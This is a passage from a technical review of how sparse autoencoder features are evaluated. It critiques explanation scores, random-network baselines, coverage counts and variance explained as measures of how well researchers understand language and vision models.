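Liu and Deng (2026) reported large effects for one kind of readable feature in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* To find the tokens that each feature directly promotes, they multiplied the feature's direction by the weights that turn a model's final activations into logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens. They called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

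They then removed up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each one with a control feature from the same layer that was active at the same token but met none of the criteria for being semantic. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its own top token more than removing the control did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and at most 0.13 for controls.

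This comparison strongly favours the semantic features. Liu and Deng selected them because their directions pointed at particular tokens, then measured the effect at the token each one pointed at most. There was no reason to expect the control to affect that token. The test confirms that the weights predict a feature's direct effect, which was its purpose, but it provides little evidence about whether semantic features matter more overall.

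Liu and Deng also used KL divergence to measure how far removing a feature shifted the whole distribution of next-token probabilities. This measure doesn't depend on the choice of token, and the gap remained, with median shifts of 0.02–0.38 for semantic features and 0.0001–0.005 for controls. A second problem is that both measurements used the prompt that activated the semantic feature most strongly, cut off where that activation peaked, while the control only had to be active there. Removing a feature subtracts its activation times its direction. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the two directions but not the activations, so removing the control may have been a much smaller change. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a control with a tenth of the activation would show about a hundredth of the shift. The measured gap ranged from about 20-fold in one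 Llama layer to several hundredfold in some Gemma layers, and unequal activations could account for much of it.

Liu and Deng's criterion is not an explanation score either, because it ignores the text that activates a feature. Their paper also contains contrary evidence. They estimated from the weights how strongly each feature would take part in the next layer's attention. In two Gemma models, the non-semantic features had higher average estimates in most layers, although in Llama's early layers the features that recognise input tokens had higher averages. A feature could matter by directing attention without promoting any recognisable set of words.

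### Strong selectivity and weak effects in a small model

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found a negative relationship between how selective a feature was and how much ablating it affected GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "When Tom and Jane went to the airport, Tom gave a letter to", where the answer is Jane. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on 2,000 such prompts and found features that were active when a particular name was the answer. For the ten most selective, Munigety compared a selectivity ratio with how much the model's preference for the right name fell when the feature was ablated. The ratio was the feature's average activation when its name was the answer, divided by its average when the same name was the repeated one, like Tom in the example.

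The correlation was −0.56. The feature for "Sid" had a ratio of 321 and an effect of 0.34 logits, while the feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. But with only ten features, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to +0.11. The correlation also depends heavily on two features, "Sid" and "Eve", and weakens to about −0.24 without them. The ratio is unstable too, since it becomes enormous whenever the activation in the denominator is close to zero. And because all ten features came from the top of a selectivity ranking, the study can't show how they compare with unselective ones.

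In a possibly more telling result from the same study, Munigety reworded the sentences and found that the features stayed strongly active for the right names, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For the "Sid" feature, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A description of when these features are active would have stayed mostly accurate, even though their average importance fell by about half.

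### Good matches that are never active

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a toy network for which the right answer was known in advance. The network compresses 32 input variables into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on it, found the dictionary item whose direction best matched each variable, and ablated that item while only that variable was present.

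Some near-perfect matches had no ablation effect because the item never responded to the variable it matched. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for two of the 22 variables, both with a cosine similarity above 0.999, where 1 means identical directions. The network had stored two variables as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single item for that line. Because an SAE's activations can't be negative, the item responded to only one of the two variables. It could still steer the output for both.

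Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77%, for a deliberately degraded SAE. That is 17 of 22 best matches, but only one of the 17 passed the study's 0.90 threshold for a good match. In a later run with stricter control of randomness, three of the 18 matches above the threshold were inactive. In a small test on GPT-2 small, one of seven matches was inactive.

These failures show the risk of judging features by direction alone. They are less of a problem for explanation scores, because a detection test would quickly reveal a feature that doesn't activate when its supposed concept is present. Despite the failures, closer matches tended to have more specific ablation effects across both SAEs in Bal's first run. Similarity had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of specificity, which is the effect on the target relative to the effect on everything else.

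### Unstable scores can hide a relationship

Even a well-designed comparison needs scores that stay roughly the same when someone measures them again. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features. Values below 0.5 count as poor. They changed either the random draw of passages or the wording of the descriptions, for SAEs on two language models:

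| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages drawn | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Passages drawn | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Wording of description | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Wording of description | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

For simulation and detection, rewording a description made little difference, but using a new sample of passages changed the ranking of features almost completely. Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs, but the choice of design accounted for no more than 11% of the variation on any metric.

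This noise weakens any correlation with importance. Even if a study measures importance perfectly, the correlation it can expect to observe is the true one multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.18, a true correlation of −1 would show up as about −0.42, and one of −0.3 as about −0.13. Simulation scores from a single draw would show almost no correlation, however strong the true one is. Averaging detection scores over ten draws would raise the reliability to about 0.69 if the errors are independent. A sample with a wider range of good and bad explanations should also give more stable rankings than the roughly 250 active features per experiment that van der Ben and colleagues aimed for.

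The averaging claim is therefore still largely untested for explanation scores. A high score doesn't show that a feature matters, because a disconnected feature could earn one, but that doesn't mean important features score lower. Huang and colleagues' swaps suggest that the relationship between score and importance is near zero for most of the concepts they tried, and the only negative correlation between scores and measured ablation effects in these studies comes from Munigety's ten features. A direct test would draw features at random, average each feature's score over many sets of passages, and ablate each feature on ordinary text, including text where it is only weakly active. If the covariance between score and importance were close to zero, a plain average of explanation scores would accurately reflect how well the important features are explained, even though individual scores couldn't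 show which features those are.

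## Can features that need no learned computation score well?

Measuring the covariance between explanation score and importance takes a large ablation study. An easier check is to score the features of a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if its features score as well as a trained network's, a high average score can't be evidence that researchers have explained something the network learned.

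### Trained and random versions of the same models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on the Pythia family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network.

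| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Before training | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Control | New noise at every token | Trained |

Re-randomising kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, because the scale of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. In the control, a word gets a different vector each time it appears, so later layers receive no consistent information about which word it was.

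Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running total of activations that each transformer layer reads and adds to. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They used fuzzing to score 100 random features per SAE and reported the AUROC, the probability that the judge model ranks a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

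In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues describe the versions' performance as similar even for the 70-million-parameter model. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other in variance explained than either was to the control.

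The pattern held for the SAEs trained on ten times as much data, and for SAEs of different sizes and sparsities. In the one-billion-parameter model, some SAEs were very small, with twice as many features as activation dimensions and only four features active at a time. These reconstructed the activations far less well, but their explanation scores were about the same. Fuzzing therefore failed to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones, just as it failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

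They couldn't make the same comparison with loss recovered, because a random network predicts text very badly even with its original activations, which leaves no good performance for a reconstruction to recover.

### Why a random network has readable features

Many of the random networks' features are active on a single token. In layer 20 of a fully re-randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have nothing else in common. Such a feature is easy to describe, and a judge who knows the description can predict its activity without understanding the passage.

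A network doesn't have to learn anything to produce such a feature. Each token enters as its own vector, and the residual stream carries that vector forward while random layers add to it. Activations on the same token therefore stay similar, and an SAE can give the token its own feature. The SAEs for the largest model had about 262,000 features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which is enough for every token to have one. The control fits this explanation, since scores fell to near chance when a token no longer had a consistent vector, even though the other weights were trained.

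Heap and colleagues also consider a more general explanation, that a random layer can preserve sparse structure already in its input. Suppose activations x are a mixture of many rarely active features z, so that x = Dz plus noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus transformed noise, which is still a mixture of the same rarely active features. In toy experiments with two-layer networks, random weights also seemed to make some inputs easier to reconstruct from a few active features. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

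### Token entropy

To measure how far a feature depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and added up its activation on each distinct token. If p(t) is the share of the total that falls on token t, then

token entropy = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

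In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, so later features depended less on single tokens. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. Trained and random models could therefore have similar explanation scores even though their features differed in a way the scores didn't measure.

Individual features in the 6.9-billion-parameter model show the same difference. In the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to have lower explanation scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained version, which also had features with both high entropy and high scores. One such feature, in layer 8, was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

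High entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract, since the control's features had consistently high entropy but were nearly impossible to describe. A feature with low entropy can also depend on learned computation. For example, a feature active on "the" only in mathematical writing would have an entropy of 0, even though the network must use the surrounding text to produce it.

### How much of an SAE is token lookup?

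Features tied to common tokens also make up much of the dictionary in trained networks. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35–45% of the features in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences. In layer 8, 76% of the features activated on a single token with no context. A minority of features in that layer responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

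Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to the training data, in which some short sequences are more than a million times as common as others. An SAE can reduce its average error a great deal by devoting features to the common ones. They therefore gave the SAE a separate table with one learned vector per token:

reconstruction = sum of active features + constant vector + table entry for the current token

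With the table, the features no longer have to reproduce what the token alone predicts, though the table doesn't affect which features are active. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table matched the reconstruction quality of SAEs without it while using about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features were active on any token presented by itself. For one SAE design, average feature complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale in a blind rating, though the sample of 20 features per SAE was very small.

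An SAE can therefore get many of its good explanations from features that record which token is present. This information still seems to matter to the model. In Pythia-1.4B, inserting an ordinary SAE's reconstruction at layer 12 raised the model's loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% when the token table was added. Part of this improvement may come from features that no longer had to represent the current token and could represent other things. But a table containing only the current token's identity probably wouldn't help so much if later layers didn't use that information.

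### Do any measures separate trained networks from random ones?

A description of a random network can be perfectly accurate. If a feature is active exactly when "Stark" appears, "active on Stark" deserves a high score whatever the network's weights are. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may faithfully describe the simple computation a random network performs. They criticize inferring an interesting learned computation from a high average score, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

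They also cite an earlier experiment on a one-layer transformer as a case in which explanation scores separated trained from random weights, but its results were more mixed. People rated the trained model's features as more interpretable, but the median automated score was higher for the random model because more of its features were active on only one token. Among the other features, the trained model scored higher. A judge model also used each description to predict which next tokens the feature would promote. Its typical accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the random one.

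Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, found a much clearer separation in models trained on chess and Othello games. The models' only input was lists of moves, so a feature for "there is a knight on f3" depends on keeping track of the board. For each such fact, the researchers found the feature that best indicated it and computed an F1 score, which combines how often the feature is right when active with the share of true cases in which it is active. They averaged these scores to measure coverage. They also tried to rebuild whole boards from features that were right at least 95% of the time when active.

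| Activations from | Chess coverage | Chess boards rebuilt | Othello coverage | Othello boards rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Heap and colleagues reply that game data differ from language, where useful concepts tend to be rare and so may already suit an SAE. But the measures also differ. Karvonen and colleagues chose facts that the current token doesn't reveal, whereas any description that fits can score well under fuzzing, including the name of a token. Karvonen and colleagues' method would be harder to apply to ordinary text, because it needs a list of such facts and a reliable way to check each one.

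### Random dictionaries in trained networks

Another kind of baseline keeps the trained network and makes part of the SAE random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three such versions. The first fixes the feature directions at random, but training still determines when each feature is active. The second lets the directions change as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stays at 0.8 or above. The third fixes the encoder's directions at random, so training can adjust only each feature's activation threshold and its contribution to the reconstruction.

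These are their averages over three runs for one SAE design in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept from other examples and uses it as a classifier. With 73,728 features, some will fit a concept by chance. The editing test transfers feature values from one word to another, for example to make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

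Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline comes close on every measure. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across two models, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

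Each editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. Even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B. The baselines nearly matched them there mainly because no version edited the model well.

The trained SAE had an explanation score of 0.90, and the version with directions near their random start had 0.88. A small gap is plausible because explanation scores depend on when a feature is active, and that version's encoder was free to learn. Its directions could also change substantially. A vector can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction at right angles to that starting point. A similarity of 0.6 is high in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity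 of only about 0.02.

The random encoder is the fairer baseline for explanation scores, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Some features could therefore score well without learned activation patterns, but most did not.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used labelled images to look for measures that pass this kind of test. They trained SAEs on the image models CLIP and DINOv2, then looked for features that turned on and off in line with human labels, such as a bird's breast pattern. One version of the method combined up to three features, in case an SAE had split a concept between them.

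They also made pairs of images that differed in one labelled property, such as a plain breast changed to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected:

alignment score = average change in features for the added property − average change in features for the removed property

If adding a property always switches its features from 0 to 1 and removing a property always switches its features from 1 to 0, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. Features that don't change in response to the edits score 0.

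On CLIP, the matching and alignment scores were clearly lower for an untrained SAE and for random activations than for trained SAEs, and the alignment score fell almost to zero. An existing metric, which measures the similarity between images that activate a feature, barely changed. Another, which measures how well an SAE preserves the nearest neighbours of the original activations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

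Scores for matching features to human labels need a baseline, because larger untrained SAEs found better matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract an untrained SAE's score when they compare SAEs of different sizes. Their alignment test changes the image and measures how the features respond, so it can't show whether those features affect what the image model does next.

### What a random baseline can show about importance

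Ablating a feature in a random language model may change the output, but the model has no useful behaviour to damage. Heap and colleagues found high explanation scores in such models, which shows that a whole dictionary of features, not just a single disconnected neuron, can score well without mattering to any task.

The averaging claim is about how scores and importance vary together within one trained network, so a random network provides no evidence for or against it. Single-token features might be among the most important in a trained model, because the model has to identify the current word as "Paris" before it can recall anything about the city. If so, the easiest features to explain would also account for a large share of the importance, and a plain average would understate how well researchers understand the important parts.

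Training can add explainable features even if a trained network and a random one have the same average score. For example, a random network in which 80% of features respond to single tokens and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.5, would have a mean of 0.82. A trained network in which half the features respond to single tokens and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.74, would have the same mean, even though its more complex features are much better explained. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the difference, and ablating features from each group in the trained network would show which group its predictions depend on more.

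## What do counts of explained units leave out?

To calculate a coverage figure, researchers choose which units to include, drop those that are inactive or too rarely active to study, set a pass mark, and count each passing unit once. Any of these steps can raise the figure without anyone understanding more of the network.

Suppose researchers can explain 300 of a dictionary's 1,000 features, so coverage is 30%. If they drop 400 rare, unexplained features, coverage becomes 300 out of 600, or 50%. If they then loosen the standard for an acceptable explanation and another 120 features meet it, coverage becomes 420 out of 600, or 70%. If a retrained SAE then replaces 60 of the explained features with three narrower ones each, all of them explained, coverage becomes 540 out of 720, or 75%.

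### Filters that come before any reading

*ScopeSAE* counts a feature as "interpretable" if its activation exceeds 15 and it has at least four active contexts in 10 million tokens of text. Of the method's 16,384 features, 5,319 qualify, compared with 2,916 for a standard SAE with the same dictionary size. No person or model checks what the features mean, so the count can include features with no discernible meaning.

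GPT-4o then rated 100 of the passing features from 1 to 5, and they averaged 4.44. The 11,065 features that did not pass, two thirds of the dictionary, were not eligible for rating, although 99.8% of the dictionary's features were active at least once on the evaluation text. If those 11,065 features had averaged 2.5, the average for the whole dictionary would have been about 3.1.

Such filters are sensible because a judge can't find a pattern in one or two examples. Most of the features they remove may also be unimportant, since ablating a feature that is only ever weakly active often has little effect. If so, the filtered pool would represent the important part of the dictionary better than a random sample would. Ablating some of the removed features would show whether they are unimportant.

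Researchers can also select features by importance from the start. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which compared six vision transformers. For each of 559 images, they took the three SAE features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, which gave them 500 to 1,300 different features per model. But they excluded about 7 to 90 features per model that were active on more than 10% of image patches, and some of those could have broad effects.

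### Where the pass mark goes

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced an alternative to the SAE in which each feature is either on or off. To score a feature, a language model looks for what the tokens that activate it have in common, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether each further example fits that description. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The paper counts a feature as interpretable if its score is above zero, so a single "yes" is enough.

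These are the paper's results for three of its six autoencoders on layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each dictionary has 8,192 features, and the percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Autoencoder | Active features | Score above zero | Share of dictionary | Share of active features | Mean score of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 5,464 | 4,140 | 51% | 76% | 0.382 |
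| Top-k SAE | 3,417 | 2,684 | 33% | 79% | 0.452 |
| Gated SAE | 1,226 | 1,026 | 13% | 84% | 0.557 |

The binary autoencoder has the highest coverage of the three as a share of the whole dictionary, but the lowest as a share of active features. Its count also depends on the judge, falling from 4,140 to 3,882 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

Cho and colleagues report that their binary autoencoder finds more high-scoring features than the other methods, but also more low-scoring ones, which pull down its average. When they kept only its best 3,500 features, the average rose from 0.382 to 0.574, the highest in the comparison. But they didn't trim the other autoencoders. Removing the 733 top-k features that scored zero would raise that SAE's average to about 0.575, and doing the same for the gated SAE would raise its average to about 0.67. The binary autoencoder's advantage over the top-k SAE is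 in the number of features, since after trimming it has 30% more at about the same average score.

Cho and colleagues think the low-scoring features are ones whose meaning doesn't show in individual tokens. They note, for example, that directions representing the task a prompt sets may have no token-level description. Such a direction could affect every answer the model gives. If many of the low-scoring features are like that, trimming them removes the hard, important features that critics say the metrics neglect. Nobody has ablated the trimmed features to check whether they are.

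### Splitting one feature into several

A larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A feature for days of the week might become seven features, one for each day. If six of a dictionary's ten features were explained, including this one, and all seven new features were explained too, coverage would rise from 60% to 75% (12 of 16). Some splits reveal more about the network, for example if it treats Fridays differently from Mondays. Otherwise, the seven explanations add little to the original one.

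An importance-weighted count is much less sensitive to splitting. Each of the seven features is active on about a seventh of the inputs that activated the original, so its average effect over all inputs is about a seventh as large. Together, the seven effects add up to roughly the original effect.

Results from Cho and colleagues suggest how large the inflation could be. An on-or-off feature can't represent an amount, so they expect their method to split a continuous quantity into several features. They tested a version that combines each group of bits into one graded feature, without changing the number of dictionary directions. With four bits per feature, the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841, and the number scoring above zero fell from 3,882 to 2,029. Yet this version reproduced the model's activations better, with 40% less reconstruction error, and its mean score rose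 slightly, from 0.360 to 0.376. Cho and colleagues didn't trace which features had merged, so splitting is a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference.

The average cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions, ignoring sign, is a common check for redundancy, but it would miss most splitting. *ScopeSAE* reports an average of 0.0202 for its own dictionary. Random directions in the same space average 0.0176. If every one of the 16,384 features had six near-copies with a similarity of 0.9, a random dictionary's average would rise only to about 0.0179, because those copies would be 6 of each feature's 16,383 possible partners. Each feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour would be a much better test.

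### A census of 70 million units

The largest count of this kind covers image models. In 2023, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reported tests with people on 767 units from nine models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. If A is the strongly activating new image and B is the other one, then

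evidence = (A's similarity to the strong examples − A's similarity to the weak examples) − (B's similarity to the strong examples − B's similarity to the weak examples)

A fixed function converts this into a probability of choosing correctly, and a unit's score is the average probability over 20 such choices. For single units, the scores correlated at 0.80 with human results. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that the highest correlation to be expected was 0.82, because of noise in the human data.

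They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, leaving out each model's first and last layers and any unit whose activation never changed. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower averages, with a correlation of −0.54. Similarly, a ResNet-50's average jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. Ranadive and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in class selectivity.

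The correlation compares whole models, so it doesn't show that the interpretable units within a model are unimportant. For example, a network might have 90 units that score 0.95 and 10 that score 0.55, for an average of 0.91. A more accurate network might have the same 100 units and 50 more that score 0.55, which lowers its average to 0.79. The extra units might account for the whole improvement, but the 90 interpretable units could still contribute most of the network's accuracy. Similarly, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best-scoring units were about equally interpretable in every model and that most of the difference between models came from the worst-scoring units. They didn't ablate any units, so their census has no measure of importance to compare with the scores.

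The census counts every unit once, so layers with more units weigh more heavily in the averages. Units in wider layers also tended to score higher. The researchers who ran the 2023 tests had avoided sampling uniformly from all units because convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers.

Colin and colleagues found a further problem with the two-image task. They repeated it for two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which contain almost no information about what the unit detects. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out the wrong image by its resemblance to the weak examples. The original scores of 83% and 80% are about 23 and 26 points above these baselines, so the transformer does better by this measure.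 The program can benefit from the same shortcut, because its evidence increases when B looks like the weak examples.

In their own study, Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. The results did not correlate significantly with ImageNet accuracy, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of capability. But the study covered only six models, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. The three correlations were −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48, about the same as in the census. The data are therefore compatible with both the negative relationship that Zimmermann and colleagues reported and no relationship.

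### Counting concepts instead of features

Researchers can also start from a list of things the model knows and check how many have a feature. This avoids counting a split concept several times. It also reveals concepts with no feature at all, which a count of features can never do. (Others count inputs, such as the share of prompts for which a circuit method gives a satisfactory account.)

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. For each SAE, a concept became more likely than not to have one at a frequency slightly below one divided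 by the number of active features. The largest SAE had about 12 million active features, so its threshold was slightly below one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need around a billion active features before a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably have its own.

SAEs thus favour common concepts as well as common tokens. An SAE can therefore have many explained features and still miss much of what the model knows. How much these gaps matter depends on the input. The missing concepts rarely come up in ordinary text, so their average importance may be tiny, but the absent feature for a borough could determine the model's answer to a question about that borough.

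Concept coverage also has a selection problem, because the researchers choose which concepts to list. Coverage would be much higher for a list of countries than for a list of London streets.

### An estimate from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with V1, the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of slides for a 2004 book chapter with David Field, Olshausen argued that much about V1 was still not understood. In another version of the talk, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, he gives the two numbers behind the title. Researchers had studied about 40% of V1's cells, and their models explained 30–40% of the variance in those cells' responses.

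share understood = share of cells studied × share of variance explained

This gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 at the low end and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 at the high end, which leaves 84% to 88%, or roughly 85%.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that existing models explain none of the variance in the unstudied cells. If they explained a fraction u of it, the total would be 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × u, using the middle of the range for the studied cells. The total is 14% if u is 0 and 35% if the models explain the unstudied cells as well as the studied ones. The product is best read as the share that researchers have shown they understand. It also weights every cell equally, so it doesn't measure how well researchers understand what V1 does for vision.

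A field can't improve this figure by studying only the cells that are easy to explain, because the cells left out stay in the denominator. The same calculation works for the autoencoders that Cho and colleagues compared. Multiplying the share of each dictionary's features that are active by the mean score gives 0.25 for the binary autoencoder, 0.19 for the top-k SAE and 0.08 for the gated SAE, the reverse of their order by mean score alone. But splitting features can still inflate this product, and unused features lower it even when they do no harm.

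### What a coverage report should list

A complete report would start with every unit and give the number left after each step. For *ScopeSAE*, the counts would be 16,384 features in the dictionary, about 16,350 active at least once, 5,319 left after the filters and 100 rated. The report would give coverage at several pass marks and filter the units from every method it compares by the same rule. It would also include coverage for an untrained network, since single-token features can pass without any learned computation, and the number of explained features that are close neighbours. If the researchers searched for particular concepts, the report would list them all and mark the ones they failed to find.

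Most coverage figures also lack an estimate of how much the excluded units matter. Researchers could estimate this by ablating a random sample of units from each excluded group, both individually and together, in case the units compensate for one another. If the excluded units carry 40% of the total importance, the explained units can account for at most 60%, even if every remaining unit has a perfect explanation.

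## Does variance explained favour large and common directions?

A coverage figure gives every unit the same weight. Variance explained has weights too, but they come from the activations: the more the activations vary in a direction, the more that direction counts. The part that an SAE misses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For activations x with reconstructions x̂ and average x̄, it is

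FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Squared lengths add across perpendicular directions, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is an average of the errors in each direction, weighted by that direction's share of the variance. Missing a direction that holds 20% of the variance adds 20 percentage points to FVU, while missing one that holds 0.02% adds 0.02 points.

A feature's contribution to the variance depends on how often it is active and how strong it is. A feature that is active on a share p of tokens, always at strength a, contributes p(1 − p)a². At strength 1, a feature active on one token in ten contributes 0.09, and a feature active on one token in 100,000 contributes about 0.00001. But the contribution grows with the square of strength, so the rare feature would match the common one if it were about 95 times as strong.

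### Massive activations

Language models contain rare but extremely large values called massive activations, which appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about, and they make attention heads concentrate on the tokens where they occur.

These values can account for most of the variance in a layer. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1 held about 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In GPT-2, PC1's share fell from 97% to 4% when they left out the first token of each text.

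To see what this does to FVU, let V be the total variance and V₁ the variance along PC1, so that PC1's share is w1 = V₁/V. The SAE's squared error splits into E₁ along PC1 and E₂ outside it:

FVU_total = (E₁ + E₂)/V = (V₁/V) × (E₁/V₁) + ((V − V₁)/V) × (E₂/(V − V₁))

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance", which gives

FVU_total = w1 × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1) × FVU_content

Their SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w1 is about 0.0011, and the SAEs left 33% of the content variance unexplained. Multiplying the two gives a total FVU of about 0.0004, or 99.96% of variance explained.

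| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Variance explained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |

The Qwen SAEs rank best in this table on total FVU but worst once PC1 is excluded, while the Gemma SAEs move from worst to second best. Total FVU is more reliable for comparing SAEs on the same layer of the same model. These SAEs share the same w1, so as long as each one reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, the one with the lower total FVU also has the lower content FVU, although the differences in total FVU look tiny.

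PC1 does matter to the model. When Delisle and Tan held its value at the overall average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same to random directions barely changed the loss. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, though, the loss barely changed when they set PC1 to its average for each token position. Those two models depend on PC1 having a large value at the right position, but that value contains almost no information about the particular text. An SAE can therefore explain nearly all the variance by reproducing a value that is important but barely depends on the text.

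### Why the most important features didn't recur

Massive activations also distort rankings of features by importance. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much ablating each one raised the loss. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature from another run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effects did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

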